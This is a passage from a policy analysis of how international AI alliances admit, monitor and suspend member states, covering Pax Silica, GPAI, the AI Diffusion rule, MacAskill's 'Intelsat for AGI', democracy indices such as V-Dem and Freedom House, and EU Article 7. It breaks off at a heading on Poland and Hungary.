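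Neither Times of Oman nor Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports any rule on leaving the new arrangement or suspending a signer. Bureaucracy Times adds that the declaration does not specify how the governments will carry it out. Much of the money is American. The State Department has announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund and up to $50 million into a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much Congress had provided for the fund. Washington could stop spending in a particular country without a vote by the other members.

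#### Why Qatar and the UAE got in

Qatar and the UAE are hereditary monarchies without competitive national elections. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, rates both "Not Free". But both have much to offer the AI supply chain. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. The UAE has cheap energy and several of the world's largest state investment funds, and in 2025 it agreed with Washington to build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

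The United States' demands of the UAE concerned China rather than elections. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, said it was removing Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. *Pax Silica*, published by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, likewise argues that Washington prefers partners that control bottlenecks in the supply chain, citing ASML as an example.

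Supply-chain position doesn't fully explain membership. The Netherlands controls one of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain, but neither it nor any other EU country signed the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, was only a guest at the launch, and its disputed status makes it awkward to include in anything that governments sign. Willingness to align with US policy on China and on regulation probably also matters. A country's form of government doesn't seem to have mattered.

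### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) shares policy advice and research but no models, so it isn't a restricted alliance. Fifteen founders launched it in 2020, and it partnered with the OECD in 2024. It now has 46 member countries and the EU. Its rules are still relevant because, at least on paper, they tie a country's membership to how it behaves after joining.

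The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions that a candidate must "meet and sustain". It must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for trustworthy AI, show that it takes an active part in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad, and be able to nominate experts in the subject. New members also pay €20,000 a year.

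A country applies by emailing an expression of interest. The OECD's staff review it and may then invite the country to fill in a form showing how it meets the conditions for membership. The applicant may attend some meetings while it waits, which lets the members see how it behaves. The existing members decide by consensus, and if they admit the country, it exchanges letters with the OECD.

GPAI's use of the word "sustain" goes further on human rights than anything in the rules of NATO, CERN or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A GPAI member that used AI to hunt down journalists would no longer meet a membership condition. But the OECD's published conditions include no monitor, review date or penalty. If the members also decided removals by consensus, the accused country could presumably block its own removal.

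The members haven't applied the human rights condition strictly when admitting countries either. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy that Freedom House rates "Not Free", belongs to GPAI. Perhaps the other members looked only at its AI policies, or perhaps no government wanted to be the only one to object. Under a consensus rule, each member has to weigh the principle against its own trade and diplomacy with the applicant. An independent panel without those ties might have decided differently.

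### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule was the most explicit attempt to rank countries by how far the United States trusted them with AI. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The US Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office.

Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips with few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could in practice buy none. All other countries were in a middle tier, capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A government in this tier could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company there could buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards.

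The rule also covered model weights, which the United States had never put under export control before. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The department made an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen allies.

The tiers didn't divide democracies from non-democracies. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Greece were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Poland, a NATO member that spends a larger share of its income on defence than almost any other ally, could buy no more chips than Qatar. The European Commission complained that the rule treated EU countries differently, although chips move freely inside the EU's single market.

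The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected, among other things, to demoting dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. Eighteen months later, nine foreign governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, including five that had been in the rule's middle tier (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE). The United States had changed its mind about what it wanted from these five countries, none of which had become noticeably more democratic in between.

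A ranking like this is easy to operate. The US government could have moved a backsliding country down a tier by amending its own regulation, without a treaty or a vote. This also makes the ranking a poor basis for an alliance, because a country that pays for data centres because of its ranking can lose that ranking after the next American election.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, Forethought published a detailed plan by the philosopher William MacAskill for an international project to build AGI. He calls the organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite body, and sets out who could join and on what terms. The plan includes a draft treaty in plain English.

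MacAskill's proposed alliance would have nine founding members. The Five Eyes countries are included because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to take part, and China because the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder. He says he deliberately chose only democracies, because a coalition of democracies seems to him more likely to lead to moral reflection, compromise and trade.

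Countries could also join later as non-founding members by buying a share of the project and agreeing to its rules. The draft treaty invites all other economies to do so, naming China, the EU and "Chinese Taipei". It also invites companies worth more than $1 trillion, though they would get no vote. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the organisation approved and could check that the model couldn't automate AI research. In return they would get a share of the profits, some influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips.

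So the founders are a club of democracies, but a non-democracy with enough money could join them. No single member would have a veto, as each has in NATO. A willing candidate gets in unless members with two-thirds of the votes decide to exclude it. The United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, so if all the shares carried votes, a founder that disagreed could sink the attempt unless later members made up the difference. (In the summary of the plan, MacAskill also asks for the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves this out.)

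Open admission is useful because China would have less reason to race if it owned shares. But easy admission makes the rules for members that misbehave more important.

Under the draft, non-members "in good standing" would get a fraction of the profits, access to some hosted models, and a promise that the project's AI would not violate their sovereignty. To qualify, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. A dictatorship that met both conditions would be in good standing, however it treated its own people. Countries that failed either condition would lose all AI-related trade. Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing also takes two-thirds of the votes.

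The draft treaty has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. It lists the enforcement of the organisation's agreements as a major decision, which also needs a two-thirds majority, but doesn't specify what the members could do to an offender. They could add an expulsion clause by amending the treaty, which needs the same majority. If they did this only after a violation, they would be writing the clause with a particular government in mind, and that government would be voting on it.

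Intelsat, MacAskill's own model, had a tougher rule. Under the 1971 agreement that made it permanent, the assembly of member states could find that a country had failed to meet its obligations and treat it as having withdrawn. MacAskill intends his proposed treaty to be temporary, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Members could decide how to handle expulsion then, but a founder that turned authoritarian soon after AGI arrived could by that time have had several years of full membership, which might be all it needed.

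### Tiers, middle powers and a coalition of democracies

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI" with tiers of membership. European countries would be at the core, and like-minded countries outside the EU could take part on other terms. At CERN, associate status mostly affects votes and dues, but in an AI laboratory that kept its best models private, the tiers would determine which models each country could use.

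Tiers also help when a member becomes less trustworthy. Moving a country from the inner tier to the outer one is a smaller step than expelling it, so allies may be more willing to do it. Demotion would limit what the country receives from then on, but it wouldn't recover know-how already shared. The waiting period for entering the inner tier therefore matters more than how quickly the other members can demote a country.

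A blueprint from the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, is aimed at middle powers. Capability is the natural admission test for a joint project among them, because the project would have only the money, chips and researchers its members contributed. The European EFAI laboratory is the nearest existing equivalent. But a small group depends more on each member, so its members are harder to suspend. If one country supplied a third of the chips, the others would hesitate to suspend it over its treatment of judges.

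A third group of proposals starts from the United States and friendly countries. Leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 discussed access for "trusted partners". At the same summit, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, urged an American-led coalition. Both companies would be obvious suppliers to it, so their advice may be self-interested.

Amodei had set out a version of the idea in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support. Eventually, even its rivals might prefer to accept. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian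 nuclear technology from the 1950s. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because India's 1974 bomb used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful use.

### Should members have to be democracies?

Jordan Ryan, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, is among the critics of a coalition of democracies. The disagreement is partly about who would be left out and partly about whether democracy is the right criterion for membership.

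The best argument for a democracy test is that sharing AI with a repressive government could help it stay in power for good. A dictator needs many people to cooperate, including police to make arrests, clerks to keep files and soldiers to fire on crowds, and regimes have fallen when they refused. AI that can read everybody's messages and do the clerks' work would make the dictator less dependent on them. Tests of capability and security would not detect this harm, because it could happen even if the government never leaked a file or broke a promise to its allies.

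Written admission criteria would also make it easier to act against a member later. The other members of Pax Silica can hardly object that the UAE isn't democratic, since it wasn't when they admitted it. NATO has the same difficulty because it admitted Portugal under Salazar's dictatorship.

If an AI alliance admits only democracies, somebody has to decide which countries count, and governments have not been good at this. President Biden invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy in December 2021, including Pakistan, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but not Singapore, Hungary or Turkey. American interests affected the choices, as critics pointed out at the time. An AI alliance with valuable models to share would face far more pressure to change its definition of democracy.

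Countries that fail the test may also turn to China, which sells AI chips and gives away the weights of some of its best models. If the United States has something to offer Abu Dhabi, it can at least ask for the removal of Chinese equipment in return. This argument for admitting such countries is strong for hosted access and for chips in data centres that American companies run, because the Americans keep some control, but it is weak for model weights. Amodei himself warned in January 2026 that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres on their soil.

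Democracies also mistreat their allies. One elected American government tapped Angela Merkel's phone, and another talked of taking Greenland by force. Both would have passed a membership test based on regime type. A country that passes may also become less democratic later. Freedom House rated Hungary "Free" when it joined the EU in 2004 and lowered it to "Partly Free" in 2019.

These objections show that democracy can't be the only test, and that outsiders should do the judging. They don't refute the point about repression at home, so it makes sense to be strictest about regime type where the shared technology would be most useful to a secret police force and hardest to take back.

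### The three tests applied to India

India fared differently under the three tests. GPAI took it as a founding member in 2020, and the Commerce Department put it in the middle tier in January 2025. That December, India neither signed Pax Silica nor took part in the launch, and people in India worried that the country had missed its chance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. India signed two months later, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Carnegie calls the accession fairly predictable but its speed a surprise.

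| Arrangement | What it tests | India's place | Rule for a member that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Shared principles, human rights, expertise | Founder, 2020 | Must "sustain" the conditions; no stated penalty |
| AI Diffusion rule | American trust; security of individual companies | Middle tier, January 2025 | Washington could change the tier |
| Pax Silica | No published test | Absent in December 2025, signed in February 2026 | None |
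| San Francisco Declaration | No published test | Signed in November 2026 | None reported |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (proposed) | Founders: intelligence ties or chips. Others: investment and obedience to the rules | Could buy in later | Two-thirds vote on enforcement, no stated penalties |

Assessments of India's democracy differ. It holds the largest elections in the world, and in 2024 voters ended the parliamentary majority of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, which then had to rely on smaller partners to govern. Freedom House nevertheless rates the country "Partly Free", citing pressure on journalists and discrimination against Muslims. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, classes it as an "electoral autocracy", a country whose elections are not fair enough for it to count as a democracy. The Indian government rejects both ratings. An alliance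 with a strict democracy test would have to either exclude India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, or reject V-Dem's classification.

Capability is easier to judge, though it depends on what the alliance needs. No Indian company makes a frontier model, and India imports its advanced AI chips. But it has an enormous market and, by its government's count, about a fifth of the world's chip-design engineers. Pax Silica, which seeks factories, minerals and engineers, gains a lot from India. A joint project to train one very large model would gain less, which fits with India's absence from MacAskill's list of founders.

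India's case also raises security concerns. India has joined three of the four main international export-control groups, but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It also buys weapons from Russia, including air-defence missiles. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped more than a thousand high-end servers with advanced Nvidia chips to Russia. The report suggests that India's re-export controls were missing very large shipments, though it doesn't show that the Indian state would leak a model, and companies in other countries have diverted chips too. An alliance that put security first would want those controls fixed before it shipped anything it couldn't switch off.

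Whether India is admitted depends largely on which test an alliance applies first. If the first test is capability, India qualifies, as Washington concluded in February 2026. If it is democracy, members argue about democracy indices. If it is security, India waits while it improves its export controls, and it has a clear idea of what to improve.

An alliance can set a different test for each thing it shares. India could get hosted access on easy terms, with some limits on police and surveillance use, because the host can end that access. Large chip shipments could depend on better controls against re-export. Receiving a copy of the weights ought to require passing tests of both security and regime type, and at the moment India doesn't clearly pass either. The same standard would rule out the UAE and Qatar, whatever agreements they have signed.

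## How can a coalition tell that a member's democracy is declining?

Democratic backsliding is harder to notice than a coup because it happens in small steps. Each step has a defence, and some healthy democracy usually has a similar rule. Political scientists and lawyers have developed methods for assessing these steps together. The methods catch large declines fairly well, but months or years late, and an alliance that relied on only one method could easily accuse more healthy members than declining ones.

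### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

V-Dem, the Swedish project that classes India as an electoral autocracy, has more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts fill in questionnaires. They rate specific matters, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, rather than democracy as a whole. Each possible answer has a written definition. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each item.

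A statistical model then combines the experts' answers. It allows for some experts being stricter than others and gives less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction from everyone else's (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, 2024). If the experts disagree widely, V-Dem publishes a wider margin of error.

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index covers the right to vote, whether voters choose the country's leaders, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem scores each from 0 to 1, then averages the weighted average of the five scores with their product. The product falls sharply if any one score is low, so a country with clean elections but a censored press can't score well.

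The Liberal Democracy Index adds the limits on a government's power, such as courts, parliament and civil liberties. Call the electoral index E and the score for these limits C. V-Dem raises E to the power 1.585, which marks down middling countries (0.5 becomes 0.33), and calls the result E′. The liberal score is then

L = 0.25E′ + 0.25C + 0.5E′C

For the United States at the end of 2025, E was 0.74 and C was 0.75, which gives an E′ of about 0.62 and an L of about 0.575. V-Dem, working from unrounded figures, published an L of 0.57.

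V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its national leader. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough. An electoral democracy needs reasonably free elections and an E above 0.5. A liberal democracy also needs a C above 0.8 and good scores for access to justice and clear laws. The United States has a C of 0.75, so it no longer counts as a liberal democracy.

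*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies a country as declining when yearly falls of more than 0.01 in its electoral index add up to more than 0.1. It counts 44 countries in decline in 2025. Ten are new to the list, including Britain and Italy.

### Freedom House and legal review

Freedom House uses a simpler method. Outside analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, up to a total of 100. Advisers and regional specialists check the analysts' conclusions, and the published score is a consensus among all of them and Freedom House's staff, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Freedom House then rates each country "Free", "Partly Free" or "Not Free". Knutsen and colleagues cite an older criticism that Freedom House counts some things twice and never clearly defined the democracy it measures.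 For years Freedom House also depended heavily on US government grants, which put it in an awkward position to judge the United States.

Legal review produces findings instead of scores. Since 2020 the European Commission has published a yearly rule-of-law report on every EU country, usually in July. Its officials examine the courts, anti-corruption work, media freedom, and other checks on government such as ombudsmen. They visit each country and take evidence from governments, journalists and campaign groups. Since 2022 they have also made recommendations and checked a year later whether governments followed them.

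The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers attached to the Council of Europe, assesses individual laws. A government or an international body requests an opinion, a few members study the law and usually visit the country, and the full commission adopts the opinion at one of its four yearly meetings. Poland's parliament changed the rules of the country's Constitutional Tribunal in December 2015, and by March 2016 the commission had concluded that the changes endangered democracy and the rule of law.

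A legal finding includes reasons, so the accused government can respond to them and its allies can name the exact law they want repealed. Legal review is less good at detecting when a government abuses a law that looks harmless on paper. A broadcast licensing law might read much like Denmark's, for example, while only the prime minister's friends get licences. The Venice Commission also covers only some countries. Its members include South Korea and Israel but not Australia or India, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave.

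### The latest scores

The table gives the scores that V-Dem published in 2026, covering the end of 2025, for countries that might plausibly join an AI alliance. "Upper edge" means that the margin of error could put the country in the class above, and "lower edge" means the class below. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reported that Freedom House changed the status of only three countries for 2025 (Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi).

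| Country | V-Dem liberal score | V-Dem class | Freedom House status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | Liberal democracy, lower edge | Free |
| Australia | 0.79 | Liberal democracy | Free |
| New Zealand | 0.79 | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Germany | 0.78 | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | Liberal democracy | Free |
| South Korea | 0.74 | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Canada | 0.74 | Electoral democracy, upper edge | Free |
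| Japan | 0.73 | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Britain | 0.69 | Electoral democracy, upper edge | Free |
| Italy | 0.64 | Liberal democracy, lower edge | Free |
| Poland | 0.64 | Electoral democracy | Free |
| Israel | 0.59 | Electoral democracy, upper edge | Free |
| United States | 0.57 | Electoral democracy, upper edge | Free |
| Singapore | 0.36 | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
| India | 0.26 | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
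| Qatar | 0.09 | Closed autocracy | Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | Closed autocracy | Not Free |

An alliance that admitted only V-Dem's liberal democracies would exclude the United States, Britain and Canada, three of MacAskill's nine proposed founders. Japan would be admitted despite scoring lower than Canada. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries between the classes arbitrary. If the alliance required "Free" status instead, every country in the table down to the United States would qualify, and members would learn little about how those countries differ.

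The American figures also show that measures can agree that a democracy is declining but differ on how much. V-Dem's liberal score for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62), about three times the next-largest fall anywhere that year. Parliamentary oversight fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61, because experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to investigate the president. Freedom House recorded a 12-point loss over two decades, under presidents of both parties. The country still has 81 points out of 100, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026), and the Economist Intelligence Unit rates it a "flawed democracy" with 7.65 out of 10.

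### Scores arrive late

V-Dem's scores describe each country on 31 December. V-Dem released its 2025 scores on 17 March 2026 (Verfassungsblog, *Losing Liberal Democracy*, 2026), and Freedom House published its own two days later (Richter, *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, 2026). A court-packing law passed in January 2025 therefore took more than fourteen months to affect a score, while one passed in December took less than three. If events fall evenly through the year, the average wait is about eight and a half months. In December 2026, neither index yet reflects anything governments have done since January.

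Slow declines take even longer to detect. A member losing 0.03 a year on the electoral index would take four years to pass the 0.1 threshold that Nord and colleagues use, and allies would then have to wait for the data to be published. Nord and colleagues date the decline back to its first year, but only once it has passed the threshold, so the backdating gives allies no earlier warning. They also keep a watchlist of countries that have gone at least three-quarters of the way to the threshold, which included Portugal, Cyprus and Bulgaria in 2026.

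Some democracy indicators change only when there is an election. V-Dem's 2025 scores for the quality of American elections are based on the November 2024 vote, so the November 2026 congressional elections can't affect the scores before the next release.

Late data can also lead an alliance to suspend a country that has already recovered. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and parliament forced him to lift it within hours. V-Dem's report of March 2025 listed South Korea as a country in decline. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office three weeks later, and by the 2026 report South Korea was close to qualifying as a country becoming more democratic. An alliance that suspended South Korea when the 2025 report came out would have done so after its institutions had already stopped martial law.

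Expert surveys can detect a decline much faster. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports experts' average rating of American democracy, out of 100, in repeated surveys. It fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April, almost a year before V-Dem published its lower score. By July 2026 it had risen to 60. The surveys cover only the United States, but an alliance could pay to have the same questions asked in every member state four times a year, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre.

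### Do the experts exaggerate?

V-Dem, Freedom House and Bright Line Watch all depend on people's judgement, and in 2024 the political scientists Little and Meng argued that this judgement may have become gloomier. Their paper, *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, used measures that need little interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and how large winning margins are. It found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Ruling parties were losing about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, though fewer journalists had been killed.

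Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap between these figures and the experts' scores. Experts who read constant coverage of Hungary and Russia may have started to see democratic decline at home too, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple counts don't capture. They thought expert bias explained at least part of the gap, and said that anyone alleging a hidden decline should have to prove it.

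Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem replied that if experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in nearly every country. But between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index fell significantly in only 32 countries and rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no significant change. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and more pessimistic experts might lower them. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any rating since 2019, and their revisions were not consistently harsher. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, found that experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than others in the same survey.

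Knutsen and colleagues also questioned the supposedly objective measures. Counting lost elections or recording term limits still requires decisions about doubtful cases. In one of the datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders working separately agreed 83% of the time on average. Term limits can mislead as well. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa abolished them to run again, while Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them as part of a change that concentrated power in his hands.

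These replies do not fully answer the original point. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. In a later article, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng answered that none of the tests directly checks for such a shift. They also asked why leaders who weaken rights don't then stay in power longer. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the experts' scores and found a decline that began later and was smaller than some indices suggest. V-Dem's own four principal investigators describe some of the 2026 report's conclusions about global decline as overstated, and note that liberal scores changed significantly in only 4 of 179 countries that year.

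Most of this dispute is about world averages, but an alliance wants to know whether one country is declining. Little and Meng say they don't dispute any individual case, and they accept that Hungary and Venezuela have declined. If experts everywhere become stricter together, an alliance can largely cancel the effect by comparing the fall in a member's score with the typical fall among the other members. That wouldn't help if experts were especially pessimistic about one heavily reported country, such as the United States.

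### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test for democratic decline gives many false alarms when decline is rare. Suppose a member has a 3% chance of starting to decline in any year, and a test catches 80% of these cases but also flags 5% of healthy members. Out of 1,000 yearly checks, 30 concern declining members, and the test catches 24 of them. The other 970 concern healthy members, and the test wrongly flags about 48 of them. Only 24 of the roughly 72 alarms, or 33%, are correct.

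If the alliance acts only when two independent tests of this quality agree, it will catch a declining member 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), or about 19 of the 30. It will wrongly flag a healthy member only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or in two or three of the 970 healthy cases. About 89% of alarms are now correct, but the alliance misses 36% of real declines.

| Rule | Real declines caught, out of 30 | Healthy members flagged, out of 970 | Share of alarms that are right |
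|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |
| Either of two independent tests | 28.8 | 94.6 | 23% |
| Both of two independent tests | 19.2 | 2.4 | 89% |
| Both of two tests that often err together | 21.6 | 24.3 | 47% |

Nobody has measured the tests' true error rates, so the percentages are illustrative. The 3% may be too low or too high. V-Dem's ten new cases among 179 countries in 2025 come to 5.6%, but that figure includes countries that were already autocracies and perhaps some false alarms. For long-established democracies, 1% might be closer, in which case an alarm from one test would be right 14% of the time, and an alarm from two tests together 72% of the time. The calculation also treats decline as yes-or-no and assumes that the tests are equally accurate in every country.

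The independence of the two tests matters more than any of these numbers. The last row of the table assumes that the second test confirms 90% of the real cases that the first one caught, but also half of its false alarms. Two groups of experts who read the same newspapers might well agree this often, so V-Dem and Freedom House make a poor pair. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) separates expert assessments, more objective data and records of particular events, each with its own weaknesses. An alliance could pair a fall in V-Dem's score with a Venice Commission opinion, or with a count of court rulings that the government has ignored.

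In an alliance of nine, one test would wrongly flag a healthy member about once every two years. Requiring two independent tests to agree would reduce that to about once every 46 years, but it would also miss a third of real declines, which is serious if the member is about to receive model weights. A sensible compromise is to open an inquiry when either test flags a member and to impose penalties only when both do.

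### Signs in the use of shared AI

A supplier that hosts the model can log members' requests, which gives the alliance evidence that older alliances lacked. If an interior ministry starts using the model to sort opposition activists' messages or compile files on reporters, the supplier could know that day, while V-Dem's experts might not hear about it for years.

Companies already look for signs that governments are using their services for surveillance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had wanted help designing tools to monitor social media. A month earlier Microsoft had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not read the stored material but had confirmed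 part of the report from its own business records, including how much storage the unit used.

Pegasus, phone-hacking software made by the Israeli firm NSO, shows what can happen without outside checks. In 2019, someone repeatedly used it to hack the phone of Polish opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza while he was running a national election campaign. The public found out two years later, when University of Toronto researchers examined the phone. In 2022, NSO told a European Parliament committee that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries and ended two of the contracts.

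Usage logs are hard to interpret. Police in healthy democracies read suspects' messages too, with a judge's permission, and a request to summarise 400 emails rarely shows whose they are. Healthy democracies also abuse surveillance. Greece's intelligence service tapped the phone of an opposition leader, Nikos Androulakis, with a prosecutor's approval, and its chief resigned over the affair in 2022. So a suspicious log is a reason to ask the member for the warrant. A missing warrant or a refusal to answer is stronger evidence of decline than the log itself.

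An alliance can treat refusing an audit as a breach if its rules say so beforehand. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. The agency's board declared it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. A similar rule would work in an AI alliance only if every member accepted the same audits. If France and the United States exempted their own armed forces, a refusal by Poland would not be evidence that Polish democracy was declining.

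Members have good reasons to object to outsiders reading their logs. Government requests contain tax records, medical files and the names of informants, so a foreign company that read them all to prevent mass surveillance would itself be carrying it out. A defence ministry's questions could reveal its war plans. American law also allows US authorities to demand data that American companies hold abroad, so allies would have to trust Washington as well as the supplier, while nobody would read the logs of American agencies in return. After the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone, German officials are unlikely to accept assurances alone.

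Automated summaries partly address the privacy objection. Anthropic described such a system, called Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and groups similar ones together, and analysts see only groups that contain enough different users. But a small team spying on twenty journalists might never form a group large enough for analysts to see. Another option is to keep the logs encrypted and open them only when a panel agrees there is specific evidence of abuse. The panel could include a judge from the country concerned.

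Usage logs that show no abuse prove very little about the state of a member's democracy. A government planning to spy on its opponents can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, and once a member has a copy of a model's weights, the supplier can't see how it uses them. An alliance should take a clear case of abuse seriously, but it should never treat the absence of one as evidence that a member's democracy is healthy.

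### Automatic triggers or political judgement?

An alliance's treaty could set a numerical threshold, for example suspending any member whose V-Dem score falls by 0.1 in a year. No member would have to accuse an ally, and the declining member's friends could not block its suspension. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency founded in 2004, is a partial precedent. It has used Freedom House scores to help decide which countries qualify for its grants, though its board can still use its own judgement.

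V-Dem does not design its scores to trigger suspensions. It recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a score that triggered a suspension one March could be revised above the cutoff the next March even if nothing in the country had changed. Nord and colleagues report that Sierra Leone and Sudan, which V-Dem listed as declining in 2025, were marginally below the threshold for that list in 2026. Triggers based on different indices would also give different results. A trigger set at a 0.1 fall in V-Dem's liberal democracy score would have applied to the United States in 2026, but one set at the loss of Freedom House's "Free" status would not have.

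People also try to influence ratings that have consequences. The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after investigators found that its leaders had pushed staff to improve China's position. V-Dem's experts mostly live in or come from the countries they rate. If they knew that a low score could end their country's access to frontier AI, some might give a higher one, and a government might try to find out who had given low scores.

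Political judgement avoids these problems because ministers can consider context. They could have seen in March 2025 that South Korea's courts were dealing with Yoon. But ministers also consider trade, military bases and the next summit, and NATO's record with Portugal, Greece and Turkey suggests they will usually delay acting.

The alliance can combine numerical scores with political judgment. If a member's democracy score fell past a set threshold, an independent panel would have to report within, say, 60 days. Its recommendation would then take effect unless a majority of the other members voted against it. Inaction would therefore not protect the accused member, as it would under a consensus rule. EU governments adopted a similar voting rule in 2011 for fines on euro countries with excessive deficits.

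How much evidence the alliance needs should depend on what it plans to do. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the democratic declines of recent decades, mostly around the end of the first election cycle. That is a strong argument against permanently expelling a member on early evidence, but not against delaying a shipment of model weights. If the alarm is false, the member gets the weights a few months late, whereas weights sent to a country whose democracy really is declining may be impossible to recover.

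## Do rules that suspend undemocratic members work?

NATO's treaty has no clause on suspending a member, but many other bodies have a democracy clause, a treaty rule that makes membership rights depend on a state remaining democratic. Governments use these clauses fairly readily against army officers who seize power in poorer countries, but rarely against elected leaders who gradually weaken democracy. An AI alliance of rich democracies would be more likely to face the second problem. The European Union (EU) has tried hardest to deal with such a leader, in Hungary, where withholding money achieved more than threatening suspension.

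### Article 7 of the EU treaty

In Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, the members commit themselves to democracy, the rule of law and human rights. Article 7 sets out what they can do if one of them breaks that commitment.

The EU can begin with a warning, which carries no penalty. A third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) may propose that the Council, where national ministers meet, find "a clear risk of a serious breach". The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires the Council to hear the accused government first. The finding also needs the Parliament's consent and the votes of four fifths of the Council's members. The accused state neither votes nor counts towards the total, so 21 of the other 26 must agree.

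A penalty requires the other national leaders, meeting as the European Council, to find unanimously that there is a "serious and persistent breach". Before they vote, the Parliament must consent and the accused government must have a chance to submit its observations. Any one of the voting leaders can block the finding by voting no. If none does, the ministers can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote in the Council, with the support of at least 19 of the other 26 states, representing at least 65% of the 26 states' combined population.

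According to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*, a member's obligations remain binding during the procedure. A suspended state would therefore still have to pay into the budget and apply laws it could no longer vote on. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

#### Poland and Hungary

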